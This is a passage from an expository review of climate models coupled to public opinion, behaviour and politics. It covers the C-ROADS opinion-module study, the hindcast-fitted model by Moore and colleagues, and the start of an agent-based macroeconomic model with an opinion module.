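People in the model notice only extremes beyond what they have become used to. The module calls this sensing, and computes it by subtracting the average of recent years from this year's count. People also forget, so a fixed fraction of the remembered events drops out every year. If *M* is the number of events in memory, *E* this year's count, *Ē* the recent average and τ the "time to forget" in years, then

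*M*(next year) = *M* + (*E* − *Ē*) − *M*/τ

Memory in this equation depends on how fast extremes are increasing, not on how common they are. Suppose the annual number of extremes rises by 0.1 each year and people compare each year with the ten before it. The ten-year average lags by 5.5 years, so a typical year exceeds it by 0.55 events. With τ = 10, memory settles at 5.5 events. If the temperature stopped rising, whatever level it had reached, the excess would disappear within ten years and memory would then halve about every six and a half years. The motive fades much as it does in Shu and Fu's forest model, although here habituation is a deliberate part of the model's psychology.

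Remembered events determine the perceived risk of climate change. Perceived risk combines with perceived efficacy, the belief that one's own choices affect emissions, to form an attitude. The module adds the social norm to the attitude, and perceived control limits how much they affect behaviour. The result is a percentage increase or decrease in emissions. The norm runs from 0 to 1, and a value below 0.5 favours behaviour that raises emissions, so the coupled model can project more warming than C-ROADS alone.

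The model applies two limits to the new emissions before returning them to C-ROADS, which calculates the next year's temperature. Emissions cannot change by more than 5 per cent in a year or fall below 20 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, which the modellers took to be the minimum that present society requires.

The model assumes that extreme weather leads to lower emissions, but disasters can also prompt other responses. For example, a town might respond to a flood by building a higher wall, which does not reduce its emissions. Anderson, Bart and colleagues (2018), in *The Dangers of Disaster-Driven Responses to Climate Change*, warn that people affected by disasters demand immediate action, and that the resulting measures may be inefficient or even harmful in the long term.

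### The results, and a baseline that is now history

Beckage, Gross and colleagues ran 766,656 simulations, each with a different combination of settings. Warming in 2100, relative to about 1850, ranged from 3.4 to 6.2°C, compared with 4.9°C in C-ROADS without the opinion module.

The 4.9°C figure is no longer a sound estimate of the warming to expect without further social change. Climate Interactive's *C-ROADS June 2023* (2023) gives a baseline of 3.3°C, down from 3.6°C in the previous version, mostly because the model now includes a feedback in which damage from warming slows economic growth. The European Commission's *5 things you should know about climate scenarios* (2026) reports that scientists no longer consider the old worst case, RCP8.5, plausible. It gives a range of 3.5 to 5.5°C for that scenario, and 4.9°C falls well inside it. Aris's *Climate modellers cut the worst case for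 the first time* (2026) reports that the highest scenario in current use reaches only 3.3°C, because earlier scenarios assumed that coal use would grow and renewables would be expensive, and neither happened. Emissions grew by an average of 1.7 per cent a year from 1990 to 2015 but have grown by only 0.8 per cent a year since 2016, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026).

Even the coolest of the 766,656 runs is thus slightly warmer than today's highest scenario, and 0.6°C above the UN's current-policy estimate of 2.8°C.

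The differences from the baseline have held up better than the projected temperatures. Behaviour lowered warming by up to 1.5°C and raised it by up to 1.3°C. Subtracting 1.5°C from the current-policy estimate of 2.8°C would not show that social feedback could hold warming to 1.3°C. When emissions are lower, extreme events increase more slowly, so people in the model have less to react to, and there are fewer emissions left to cut. The current-policy estimate also already includes whatever public concern has achieved so far.

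The average warming across all the paper's runs was 4.9°C, the same as without the module, because the cooling and heating runs cancelled out. In NIMBioS's *Curbing Climate Change* (2018), a release from the mathematical biology institute that co-hosted the project, Louis Gross, the institute's director and a co-author of the paper, said the key result was "some rational basis for hope". In the model, a plausible-looking chain of reactions could cut warming substantially, but other settings increased it by almost as much, and the grid of settings gives no reason to think the hopeful ones more likely.

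### Which assumptions moved the temperature

| Runs included | Warming in 2100 | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.4–6.2°C | 2.8°C |
| Short-lived changes in behaviour | 4.8–5.0°C | 0.2°C |
| Lasting changes in behaviour | 3.4–6.2°C | 2.8°C |
| Logistic response | 3.4–6.2°C | 2.8°C |
| Linear response | 3.4–5.9°C | 2.5°C |
| Cubic response | 3.6–5.2°C | 1.6°C |

The largest contrast is between short-lived and lasting changes. People who turn down a thermostat or drive less can go back to their old habits next month, while insulating a house, buying a hybrid car or passing a law has effects that persist. Beckage, Gross and colleagues conclude that policy should concentrate on lasting changes.

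That is good advice, but the simulations add little support for it, because their result follows almost entirely from how the two modes are defined. In the short-lived mode, the module recalculates the percentage change from scratch each year, while in the lasting mode it adds each year's percentage to the total from earlier years. Suppose concern produces a 1 per cent cut every year for fifty years. In the short-lived mode, emissions in the fiftieth year are 1 per cent below what they would have been. In the lasting mode, ignoring the limits, the cuts have added up to 50 per cent of the emissions that behaviour can affect. The model can't show how much real concern leads to lasting changes, such as new boilers and legislation, and how much to short-lived ones, such as adjusting thermostats, or how often a later government repeals the legislation.

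If the norm favours higher emissions, the lasting mode also adds each year's increase to the pool. This is why it produces both the hottest and the coolest runs.

The three response curves describe how strongly people react as extremes become more frequent. On the logistic curve, people react sharply to the first changes, and their reaction grows little after that. On the cubic curve, they hardly react at first and then react strongly. The linear curve lies between the two. For example, a moderate signal of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 stays at 0.3 on the linear curve, falls to 0.027 on the cubic curve, and can rise to 0.9 on a steep logistic curve. These values are illustrative, not the model's own. A society that reacts early has much more influence over the temperature in 2100 because early cuts keep carbon out of the air for longer.

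Scientists can now estimate how far climate change raised the odds of a particular heatwave, and the modellers suggest that publicising such estimates quickly might move the public towards the logistic curve. However, each run uses the same curve for all the social components, so the logistic curve amplifies the norm along with the alarm. In this model, a faster reaction therefore helps only if the norm is not strongly against action. The hottest 3 per cent of runs averaged 5.7°C and the coolest 4 per cent averaged 3.8°C. Both groups had a logistic curve, lasting changes and fairly high perceived control, but the norm was below 0.35 in the hottest runs and above 0.55 in the coolest.

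Perceived control also acts as an amplifier. When people feel unable to change anything, warming stays near 4.9°C even if the norm strongly supports mitigation. When they feel able, the norm largely determines the direction of the change. The effect is asymmetric, since a norm slightly below 0.5 still goes with some cooling if control is high, apparently because increasingly frequent extremes keep attitudes favourable enough to outweigh the norm. The modellers give community solar groups as one example of a policy that could raise both control and the norm, because they help with finance and let people see their neighbours signing up.

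Efficacy, sensing and forgetting had little influence outside the most extreme runs, although faster forgetting was associated with the hottest ones. So the part of the module that turns weather into memory, and makes the coupling two-way, mattered less than settings that stay fixed throughout a run. The comparison with plain C-ROADS can't separate their effects, because plain C-ROADS lacks both the feedback and the fixed settings. A cleaner test would keep the norm and control unchanged and hold extreme events at their 2010 frequency.

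The model also assumes that emissions can never fall below 20 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Health Policy Watch puts current emissions at roughly 40 billion tonnes a year, so humanity can at most halve them in this model and can never reach net zero. A society that started from today's level and cut emissions at the maximum rate of 5 per cent a year would reach the floor in about 14 years and stay there while the planet kept warming. When Beckage, Gross and colleagues removed the floor, the lowest temperature fell by another 0.6°C, to about 2.8°C. Their list of key assumptions does not include an upper limit on emissions.

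The 5 per cent limit is easier to defend. According to Carbon Brief's figures, countries' current pledges would reduce emissions by 11 to 15 per cent between 2025 and 2035, or under 2 per cent a year. UNEP's scenario for returning to 1.5°C after an overshoot requires a 45 per cent cut by 2035, or nearly 6 per cent a year. The limit therefore allows much faster change than governments have promised, but slightly slower change than the UNEP scenario requires.

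### Behavioural and physical uncertainty

The paper is best known for claiming that behavioural uncertainty is about as large as physical uncertainty. The behavioural uncertainty is the 2.8°C difference between the coolest and hottest runs. To estimate the physical uncertainty, the modellers switched off the opinion module and varied climate sensitivity, the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide, from 1.5 to 4.5°C. Warming in 2100 then ranged from 2.9 to 6.4°C, a spread of 3.5°C.

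The two numbers have the same unit but measure different things. The range for climate sensitivity was the IPCC's "likely" range at the time, meaning the panel gave it at least a 66 per cent chance of containing the true value. The panel based it on temperature records, evidence from past climates and physical models. The behavioural range is the distance between the two most extreme results on a grid of settings. No one assigned probabilities to the settings, so a world that holds to one extreme norm until 2100 counts as much as a world with a moderate one. A finer grid between the same end points would add millions of simulations but no information about which settings are realistic.

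The behavioural spread also changes with modelling choices that have little to do with psychology. Without the floor on emissions, it grows to about 3.4°C, almost the same as the physical spread. With the cubic curve alone, it shrinks to 1.6°C, less than half the physical spread. There is an argument for that curve, since people have been slow to react to warming so far, which is why Bury and colleagues gave their own cost curve a flat start. If behaviour changes only in short-lived ways, the spread is 0.2°C and the headline result no longer holds.

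Estimates of physical uncertainty also change. In 2021 the IPCC narrowed its likely range for climate sensitivity to between 2.5 and 4°C, which by interpolation would cut the 3.5°C spread roughly in half. Behaviour would then look more uncertain than physics, even though nothing new had been learned about behaviour. Both spreads were also calculated for the old high-emissions baseline, and neither carries over to a world with lower emissions.

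A weaker version of the claim holds, which is that in 2018 nobody had the evidence to rule out social responses that would shift warming by more than a degree in either direction. That is a good reason to study them. Beckage, Gross and colleagues also infer that researchers should spend similar effort on quantifying each kind of uncertainty. This doesn't follow even if the spreads are equal, because the value of research depends on how far it can narrow the range. Researchers might resolve much of the uncertainty about perceived norms with a decade of surveys, or they might find that the norms shift too unpredictably to forecast.

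The later review by Beckage and colleagues is more careful on this point. It distinguishes the system's possible behaviour, which can be explored with a parameter sweep, from probable outcomes, which require data to estimate. Worldwide measurements of risk perception, norms or trust are scarce, and even large surveys often don't repeat their questions, so they provide little evidence of how these quantities change over time.

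The same review gives a reason why adding behaviour might *reduce* uncertainty. If severe warming provokes strong mitigation and mild warming provokes little, very high and very low warming both become less likely. For example, in some settings of the 2018 model, a climate sensitivity of 6°C fell to an "effective" sensitivity of 3.3°C once people could respond. Doubling carbon dioxide would still eventually warm the simulated planet by 6°C, but people experienced so many extreme events that they cut emissions sharply. The resulting warming was roughly what a much less sensitive climate would have produced without that response.

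This result depends on settings in which alarm leads to mitigation, and 6°C lies outside the range used for the physical figure. Still, it is evidence against treating behavioural and physical uncertainty as separate amounts that can be compared. The climate's sensitivity affects how much people react, and their reaction changes how much that sensitivity matters. Varying both together could give a range narrower than the sum of the two spreads, or narrower than the physical spread alone if supportive responses are the realistic ones.

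### A norm that nobody can change

Bury and colleagues objected to the model's lack of social learning and to its norm, which is a fixed input that does not respond to what the population does.

The objection matters because the norm separates the coolest group of runs from the hottest. Among runs with lasting changes in behaviour, those with a norm above 0.55 averaged 4.5°C and the rest 5.1°C, so the modeller's choice of norm determines much of the result. A fixed norm also produces odd societies in the runs where alarm overrides a mildly unfavourable norm. People there go on cutting emissions for decades while still believing that others neither do so nor approve. A lag of eighty years is hard to believe, even though perceptions do lag behind behaviour and the theory concerns perceived norms rather than actual ones.

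If the norm followed behaviour, as it does in the 2019 model, such cases would not arise. The range of temperatures might not narrow, though, because norms of this kind push populations away from the middle, which could leave fewer moderate outcomes and more at both extremes.

Beckage, Gross and colleagues describe their model as one example that relies heavily on a single theory, and they call for tests with other social and climate models. The later review by Beckage and colleagues cites a count of 86 theories of human behaviour that could be candidates for those social models, though few have been turned into equations.

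Choosing a single theory does not determine the equations either. Muelder and Filatova (2018), in *One Theory*, programmed the theory of planned behaviour in three ways, two of them adapted from earlier studies. Their agent-based model, which simulates many separate individuals, represented 5,800 homeowners in the Dutch municipality of Dalfsen deciding whether to install solar panels. All three versions used the same local data. In two, perceived control was a barrier, so a household that could not afford panels did not install them, however much it wanted them. In the third, perceived control was one consideration among several, and enough enthusiasm could outweigh a lack of control. The versions also differed in how households made the final choice. Their results differed in kind as well as in size. Perceived control was also among the most influential settings in the C-ROADS study, which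 modelled it as a constraint on action in all 766,656 runs.

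## A model in which public opinion sets climate policy, partly fitted to past data

The models in the last two sections turn opinion or alarm directly into lower emissions, without modelling policy. Moore, Lacasse and colleagues (2022), in *Determinants of emissions pathways in the coupled climate–social system*, add a political system in which public opinion changes climate policy and policy changes emissions. They also ran the model over recent years and compared the results with opinion polls and carbon prices, then used the comparison to favour some settings over others. The earlier models had no such check on their social parameters.

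### Six components and the loops between them

The cognition component turns the weather into a perception of climate change. The opinion component tracks how many people support climate policy, oppose it or are neutral, and the adoption component tracks how many have changed their own behaviour. The policy component converts public opinion into a carbon price, which also stands in for regulations and subsidies of equivalent strength. The emissions component then calculates how far emissions fall below RCP7.0, a baseline without climate policy in which the world warms by 3.9°C by 2100. Finally, a small climate component tracks carbon in the air, the upper ocean and the deep ocean, and computes the temperature.

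In DICE, the economic model described in the first section, an imaginary decision-maker chooses the best carbon price for the whole world. In the model by Moore and colleagues, simulated politics determines the carbon price, and no planner optimises it. The later review by Beckage and colleagues describes this as the difference between asking what society should do about climate change and what it will do.

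Eight feedbacks connect the components. The main ones are:

| Feedback | How it works | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Perception of climate change | People notice warming and support policy, which lowers emissions | Balancing |
| Temperature and emissions | Warming slows economic growth, which lowers emissions | Balancing |
| Social conformity | People adopt the opinions and habits of those around them | Reinforcing |
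| Credibility | Supporters who change their own behaviour persuade others, some of whom do the same | Reinforcing |
| Expressive force of law | A new law signals approval, which raises support for further laws | Reinforcing |
| Political interest | A policy creates groups that benefit from it and press for more | Reinforcing |
| Learning by doing | Installing clean technology makes it cheaper, so people install more | Reinforcing |

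Small differences can grow because the model has so many reinforcing loops. In *How Politics, Society and Tech Shape the Path of Climate Change*, a release from UC Davis, the lead author's university, Moore says that a small change in public support or political responsiveness can sometimes set off a cascade that transforms emissions over the century. The balancing loop through perception is slower because temperature takes a long time to respond to emissions. In *Climate change and opinion dynamics models*, a review of this kind of work, Shin, Constantino and colleagues (2025) point out that faster reinforcing loops may therefore overcome it.

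The evidence for these loops is uneven. Engineers and economists have measured learning by doing many times, but the evidence for the expressive force of law comes mainly from qualitative studies. On UVA Law's *Free Range Podcast* (2022), the host, law professor Michael Livermore, doubted that anyone could measure this force, since the social change that leads to a court ruling may also cause the shift in opinion that follows. Livermore and Moore agreed that *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 US Supreme Court ruling on abortion, may even have stirred up opposition. Moore and colleagues set the feedback from law to opinion to zero in some runs to see whether it mattered.

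### How opposition can outlast the evidence

Moore said on the podcast that basically everyone in the model would support climate policy straight away if they could perceive warming accurately. Two biases stop this from happening.

One bias is the shifting baseline, in which people judge the weather against what they have recently come to regard as normal. Moore and colleagues assume that this sense of normal adjusts over about five years, a figure from Moore's earlier work with Twitter data. This adjustment resembles the habituation in the C-ROADS study. The other bias is biased assimilation, in which people give more weight to evidence that fits what they already think. Supporters of climate policy notice unusual warmth and opponents notice unusual cold. These perceptions then strengthen the opinions that shaped them, which creates another reinforcing loop.

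In Resources' *Fitting Behavior and Politics into Climate Models, with Fran Moore*, an interview published by a Washington research institute, Moore describes the combination of a shifting sense of normal weather and a bias against unwelcome evidence as very powerful. A simplified calculation, separate from the model's own equations, shows why. Suppose the world warms by 0.025°C a year and local temperatures vary around that trend with a standard deviation of 0.5°C. If people take the average of the previous five years as normal, their baseline is three years behind, and a typical year feels only 0.075°C warmer than normal. Averaged over all years, warm departures from normal come to 0.24°C and cold ones to 0.16°C. An opponent of climate policy who gives warm departures less than about 69 per cent of the weight of cold ones will conclude that the climate is cooling, and would still conclude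 this after another century of warming at the same rate.

If people instead remember the original climate, a typical year after fifty years is 1.25°C warmer than their normal, and years colder than that normal are rare. To perceive cooling, the opponent would have to give warm years less than a thousandth of the weight of cold ones. Biased assimilation therefore distorts perception most when the baseline shifts, because people then keep experiencing years that seem cold. With a shifting baseline, only faster warming makes the bias harder to sustain. If warming is twice as fast, the opponent must discount warm years by more than half, rather than by a third, to keep perceiving a cooling climate.

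This lets the model produce lasting opposition on a warming planet, which a rule that links concern directly to global temperature cannot easily do. It also makes the results depend heavily on how strong the biases are. Moore told Resources that even the basic effect of perceived climate change on opinion isn't necessarily well established. The field studies discussed later address that question.

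### Personal behaviour as a form of persuasion

Environmentalists and economists have long argued about whether personal sacrifices matter. Moore, who is trying to eat less meat, says that doing so has little effect on emissions and would still have a relatively small effect if everybody did it. Individuals don't decide how a country generates electricity or lays out its cities. But someone who makes a personal sacrifice is a more credible advocate of collective action, and in the model this makes supporters of climate policy more persuasive. If they win over enough people, policy changes, and the new policy brings down emissions.

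In some versions of the model, this effect led personal behaviour to tip the whole system towards strong climate policy. Such versions were uncommon under the settings Moore and colleagues considered realistic, so the effect plays little part in the projections. It also depends on other people seeing what a person does. A household that insulates its loft without anyone noticing still saves carbon, but it doesn't persuade its neighbours to do the same. Shin and colleagues draw a related lesson from other opinion models, that making changes visible to neighbours is likely to achieve more than encouraging neighbours to talk.

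Persuasion also requires contact between people who disagree. Homophily, the tendency to associate with people like oneself, reduces that contact. When it is strong, supporters mostly influence other supporters, and pressure to conform keeps each group in its existing view. AGCI's *May 2022 Research Review*, from a climate research institute, reports that strong conformity around pro-environmental behaviour distinguishes the coolest group of runs. The hottest runs also have strong conformity, but with a divided social network.

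In the model by Bury and colleagues, conformity delayed mitigation because only 5 per cent of people were mitigating at the start. Moore and colleagues start from opinion polls in rich countries, where support for climate policy is already fairly widespread, so conformity tends to spread support unless homophily prevents it. Both starting points are reasonable, since the first describes behaviour and the second describes opinion, and supporting a policy is much easier than living by it. But the modeller's choice of whether people imitate opinion or behaviour largely determines whether conformity will help.

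Many climate policies have majority support in the United States, but Republicans and Democrats both underestimate it. *Can homophily explain public underestimation of climate policy support?* (Landgren, Nagpal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the structure of social networks could account for this. Homophily, the tendency to associate with similar people, was enough to explain why opponents underestimate support more than supporters do. For supporters to underestimate it too, they had to mix disproportionately with opponents, so homophily had to differ greatly between the two sides. Adding media bias produced realistic errors even when homophily was equal on both sides, although the evidence for such bias in coverage of climate policy is mixed.

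Real supporters of climate policy underestimate how many people agree with them. This is hard to reproduce in any opinion module where people learn about the norm only from their acquaintances. With equal homophily on both sides, supporters would mostly know other supporters and so overestimate their numbers. Moore and colleagues' model has no separate media component that could correct this. If underestimating their numbers makes real supporters keep quiet, conformity will spread support more slowly than the model suggests.

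### From public support to a carbon price

A government may not adopt a climate policy even if a majority supports it. Moore and colleagues represent this gap between opinion and policy with status quo bias, a political science term for the inertia of institutions, which may respond only slowly to changes in public opinion. In the model, status quo bias has to cover many factors, including lobbying, electoral rules, coalition bargaining and the difficulty of passing laws.

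A simple equation illustrates how such a bias can work. It is a simplification and not the equation in the paper. Let *D* be net support, the share of people who support climate policy minus the share who oppose it. While *D* is positive, the carbon price rises each year by

*m* × *D*^*p*

where *m* sets the overall strength of the political response and *p* sets the status quo bias. With *p* = 1, doubling net support doubles the yearly rise in the price. With *p* = 3, it multiplies the rise by eight. Politicians with a high *p* almost ignore a narrow lead for climate policy but respond sharply to a wide one.

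Under the first rule, every convert has the same effect on policy, but under the second, early converts have almost no visible effect and the same effort produces results later. This difference matters to campaigners, and even more to anyone who tries to estimate *m* and *p* from historical data.

### Fitting the model to eight years of history

Hindcasting means running a model over a past period and comparing its output with what happened. Moore and colleagues ran theirs from 2013 to 2020 and compared it with surveys of climate opinion by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, and with World Bank data on carbon prices, both for nine rich countries. They used the comparison to constrain nine parameters jointly. They gave more weight to combinations of parameter values that reproduced the record better, instead of choosing a single best combination.

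Fitting the model to past data can provide information about quantities that nobody has measured directly, such as how strongly a neighbour's opinion influences one's own. If the model is right about how that influence affects public opinion, past changes in public opinion provide some evidence of its strength. Beckage and colleagues describe this as using the causal relationships in the model to infer the likely values of parameters that are hard to observe. The inference therefore depends on the model having those relationships right. If the model leaves out newspapers, for example, the estimated effects of neighbours or the weather will include the effect of newspapers.

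Moore and colleagues constrained two more parameters in a separate fit, using a study of how carbon prices had affected emissions in Sweden. These two concern how well policy works rather than how it comes about. They sampled the remaining 11 parameters without such a fit. Existing research gave good estimates for some of these, such as the rate at which clean technology gets cheaper as people install more of it, but there was very little evidence for others.

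Moore said on the podcast that the data constrained the parameters of the political and energy systems more than other parts of the model. How people perceive climate change was among the least certain parts, and no data measured it directly. At the rate of warming assumed above, the world warmed by only about 0.2°C during the fitting period, so the data are a weak test of how people will respond to another one or two degrees. Yet perception was one of the three most important influences on the results, along with technology and political responsiveness.

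The World Bank data record only actual carbon prices, but the model's carbon price stands for all climate policies, including the less visible regulations that, as Peng and colleagues observed, politicians have come to prefer. A country that responded to public concern with fuel-economy standards and solar subsidies could therefore look unresponsive, and fitting the model to these data would overestimate the country's status quo bias.

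Using data from nine rich countries also limits what the fit can establish, because most of the world's emissions come from elsewhere. According to AGCI, how long poorer countries take to follow richer ones is one of the features that separate runs with less warming from runs with more. Opinion surveys and carbon prices from rich countries do not measure that delay.

### Why different settings can fit the same past

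Suppose that net support stayed at 0.2 throughout the fitting period and that the carbon price rose by $1 a year. In the simple equation above, *m* = 5 with *p* = 1 reproduces this exactly. So does *m* = 125 with *p* = 3. The data give no reason to prefer one pair to the other, but their forecasts differ:

| Net support *D* | Yearly rise in carbon price, *m* = 5 and *p* = 1 | Yearly rise in carbon price, *m* = 125 and *p* = 3 |
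|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $0.50 | $0.13 |
| 0.2 (fitting period) | $1 | $1 |
| 0.4 | $2 | $8 |
| 0.6 | $3 | $27 |

Statisticians call this a lack of identifiability. The data determine a combination of the two parameters but not either one separately, because a change in one can compensate for a change in the other. Even a century of data would not separate the two rules if net support stayed at 0.2. Variation in *D* would help. Data from nine countries with different levels of support could separate the rules if all nine governments responded to opinion in the same way, but much of that advantage disappears if each has its own *m*.

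The same difficulty affects the social parameters. Opinion may barely move for eight years because supporters and opponents never meet, or because they meet often but fail to persuade each other. A model with high homophily and strong persuasion can therefore match the same polls as one with low homophily and weak persuasion. More credible advocates would help in the second case but make little difference in the first, where opponents never hear them.

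A joint fit can keep both explanations and carry the uncertainty into the forecast, which is better than picking one set of parameter values and treating it as known. But when both explanations fit the data equally well, the weight each one receives comes from the parameter ranges the modellers chose before they saw any data.

Physical modellers face the same problem, and their standard solution is to add other kinds of data. *How to train your model* describes calibrating Hector, a simple climate model. The search could not find a unique set of parameters, because changes in some of them cancelled out changes in others. Adding further kinds of data, including the flow of heat between the atmosphere and the ocean, solved the problem. Two parameter sets that produce the same surface temperature can differ in how much heat the ocean absorbs, so data on heat flow can distinguish them.

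The equivalent for an opinion model would be data on who talks to whom, or surveys that follow the same people for years and record when they change their minds. Beckage and colleagues see promise in using mobile-phone and internet data to map social networks, though they warn that online behaviour captures only a small part of people's social surroundings and may over-represent certain incomes and ages. They also cite Konc and colleagues, who set the parameters of an agent-based model using a representative survey of Spanish households about particular climate policies. Such surveys are a good source for a model's starting opinions, but they provide less information about how quickly opinions change, which a forecast to 2100 needs most.

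### The 100,000 runs

After the fitting, Moore and colleagues ran the model to 2100 100,000 times, drawing new values for the uncertain parameters each time. They grouped runs with similar paths of policy and emissions into five clusters. Average warming in the clusters ranged from 1.8 to 3.6°C above the 1880–1910 level.

The largest cluster, called the modal path, contained 48 per cent of the runs and reached 2.3°C of warming. On this path, climate policy becomes much stronger over the next two decades, and emissions peak in the 2030s and reach zero around 2080. Warming stayed below 2°C in 28 per cent of all runs, and was between 1.8 and 3.0°C in more than 90 per cent.

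Warming stays high for different reasons in different runs. In some, a divided society or biased perception prevents support for climate policy from spreading. In others, most people want stronger policy but political institutions don't respond. In still others, clean technology happens to stay expensive, so an ambitious policy achieves little. These distinctions are probably the model's most useful result, since another public information campaign would do little for a country where most people already want stronger policy. They also depend less on the exact percentages than the headline figures do.

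The model's design partly determines both ends of the temperature range. The model calculates emissions as reductions from a baseline that leads to 3.9°C of warming, which is therefore a rough upper limit. It includes no technology for removing carbon dioxide from the air, so the most a society can do is stop emitting. Moore acknowledges that substantial progress in carbon removal could bring temperatures below those in the simulations.

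The modal path also closely resembled the emissions that countries had pledged for 2030 and 2050 under the Paris Agreement. Moore and colleagues had not used the pledges to design or fit the model, and Moore called the match surprising. The match is better evidence than the hindcast, which can't independently test parameters that were chosen partly by using it. But the match is with promised emissions, not actual ones. The pledges also arose from the same politics as the opinion polls and carbon prices used in the fit, and a model with quite different mechanisms could have produced the same two emissions totals.

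### When a share of runs becomes a probability

These results could easily be read as a 28 per cent chance of staying below 2°C. Sea-wall planners need a figure like that, and the standard scenarios don't include one.

The share of runs that reach a given outcome depends on how the modellers sampled the parameters. In an invented example, warming exceeds 3°C only when homophily is above 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the modellers sample homophily evenly across the whole scale, 20 per cent of runs will exceed 3°C. If they decide that values below 0.5 are unrealistic and sample evenly from 0.5 to 1, the share doubles to 40 per cent, even though the model itself hasn't changed.

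The sampled distribution is a prior, a statement of what someone believes before seeing the data. Plentiful data can correct a poor prior, but when the data are uninformative, the prior carries over to the result almost unchanged. In this model, 11 of the 22 parameters were not fitted in this way, and trade-offs between parameters make some of the others harder to estimate. The 28 per cent is a probability for someone who accepts the priors and the equations. Someone who replaced one of the priors could run the same code and get a different number without making a mistake.

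This is still a clear improvement on the C-ROADS study, whose grid gave extreme and moderate settings equal weight. Moore and colleagues stated their beliefs explicitly and updated them where they had data, and readers can challenge them on particular points. They also word their main conclusion with some care, writing that their "parameterized model implies a high likelihood" of faster emissions cuts. The university's release is less careful, citing "a strong probability of warming between 2 and 3 degrees" without mentioning that the probability depends on the model.

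Other methods give some support to the middle of the range. Venmans and Carr, in *Literature-informed likelihoods of future emissions and temperatures*, reviewed expert judgements, the costs of cutting emissions, trends in technology and the supply of fossil fuels. They concluded that emissions far above current-policy scenarios, or far below current pledges, are relatively unlikely. Their approach does not rely on assumptions about homophily or biased assimilation, but it starts from much the same policies and technology costs as the model, so the two could both be wrong if a shock changed those.

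### One climate, and a society with fixed habits

Moore and colleagues used a single set of climate parameters for all 100,000 runs, so the range of 1.8 to 3.6°C doesn't include uncertainty about the physics. For SSP2-4.5, the IPCC gives a best estimate of 2.7°C and a range of 2.1 to 3.5°C. Scaling that range in proportion to the modal path's 2.3°C gives roughly 1.8 to 3.0°C, so climate uncertainty on that path alone is about as wide as the interval that holds more than 90 per cent of the runs.

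Each run also draws a level of homophily, a degree of status quo bias and a strength of persuasion, and keeps these social parameters fixed for 80 years, until 2100. Opinion, policy and emissions can therefore change only under fixed rules. In that time, a country could rewrite its constitution or replace its media. Few people in 1942 would have guessed how voters in 2022 would get their news.

Fixed rules may be an acceptable approximation for climate policy, but they would be a much worse one for the disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which *m* and *p* would themselves change over time. Even over a period when both were constant, eight years of polls and prices could not separate them, so estimating how fast they drift would be harder still.

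### Missing feedbacks and a test after 2020

The eight feedbacks came out of an interdisciplinary working group that included ecologists, specialists in system dynamics and a psychologist. On the podcast, Moore said the group was interested in social tipping points and tended to look for reinforcing feedback "in the positive direction", meaning towards climate action. Moore wanted more political scientists and lawyers involved in future versions.

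The model has two notable omissions. The first is the public reaction to rising energy prices. A fast-rising carbon price can turn voters against climate policy, and Moore said that including this would definitely change the results. France's fuel-tax protests of 2018 fell within the fitting period, so the model was fitted to years when this feedback was operating, even though it has no term for it. Livermore raised the second omission, which is damage to the state. Floods, migration and economic losses could leave governments too busy or too weak to cut emissions, which would lead to more warming and more damage. Moore expected this loop to split the futures into two groups, with some societies trapped in permanent emergency response.

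Including either omitted factor would tend to raise projected warming, and sampling the existing parameters more thoroughly would not correct for leaving them out. This is structural uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about which equations belong in the model. It is a reason to regard the 28 per cent as optimistic, but it does not provide a way to calculate a better figure. Economists have since reused some of the model's terms in a simulation of a whole economy, where the costs of climate policy can affect household opinion directly.

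Events since 2020 have so far tested the projections only weakly. Global emissions have kept rising, which is consistent with the modal path, where they don't peak until the 2030s. The path's 2.3°C of warming still lies between UNEP's latest projections for countries' pledges with and without their net-zero targets. It is half a degree below UNEP's projection for current policies, so the modal path is a forecast that politics will close much of that gap.

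Moore proposed using the carbon price as an earlier test than emissions, which respond slowly and also depend on luck with technology. In the more optimistic futures, climate policy becomes stricter quite rapidly in the near term, so the carbon price over the ten years or so after 2022 should show whether one of those futures is under way. The test will have to include regulations and subsidies, converted into an equivalent carbon price, and the model's starting point will need to be refitted. Moore was almost certain that the same exercise done 10 or 15 years earlier would have projected substantially more warming, because public opinion and carbon pricing had both advanced since then. A refit after several years of retreat would presumably raise the projection again.

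## Opinion modules attached to macroeconomic models

Moore and colleagues left out the anger of voters who lose money or work because of a climate policy. Modelling that anger requires a simulated economy in which a carbon tax can put people out of a job. *Opinion dynamics meet agent-based climate economics* (Lackner, Fierro and Mellacher, 2025) attaches an opinion module to such an economy and fits the module to surveys from 26 European countries. Its model is one of the first to combine opinions with an agent-based simulation of a whole economy.

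### An economy with a single household

The economic component is a macroeconomic model called DSK, short for "Dystopian Schumpeter meeting Keynes". It draws on Joseph Schumpeter, who explained growth by innovation, and John Maynard Keynes, who explained unemployment by weak demand. Many separate firms make consumer goods or machines, borrow from banks and sometimes go bankrupt. The model doesn't force supply to equal demand, so a policy can cause a slump that lasts for years. Standard models of climate policy largely leave out such slumps.

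A single energy company supplies all the firms. When it needs new capacity, it compares the cost of building a green plant with the cost of running a fossil plant over a set payback period, and chooses the cheaper option. A carbon tax favours green plants by making fossil plants more expensive to run. But until the company has replaced its fossil plants, the tax also raises the price of energy. Firms pass the full increase on to customers, so real wages fall, sales drop and firms lay off workers. The economy recovers once green plants have brought the energy price back down.

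Lackner and colleagues used a version of DSK that resembles the European Union. It reproduces many statistical patterns of real business cycles, but its unemployment and investment fluctuate too much relative to output. Unemployment is the only way an economic slump directly affects opinion in the combined model, so if the simulated slumps are too deep, the resulting loss of support will also be too large.

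DSK treats all households as one agent, which earns wages, pays taxes and buys goods. It has an unemployment rate but does not model individual unemployed people. The opinion module contains 24,603 households, each modelled on a person who answered a 2019 wave of Eurobarometer, the European Commission's regular survey of public opinion.

### Turning an unemployment rate into unemployed people

Each year the module takes three things from DSK: the rise in global temperature, the change in the unemployment rate, and the shares of green and fossil plants in the energy company's capacity. Everyone experiences the same temperature, but DSK does not specify who loses a job, so the module chooses people at random. If unemployment rises by 2 percentage points, about 490 households lose their jobs. Another 7 per cent of employees lose theirs each year through ordinary turnover, and randomly chosen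 unemployed people replace them.

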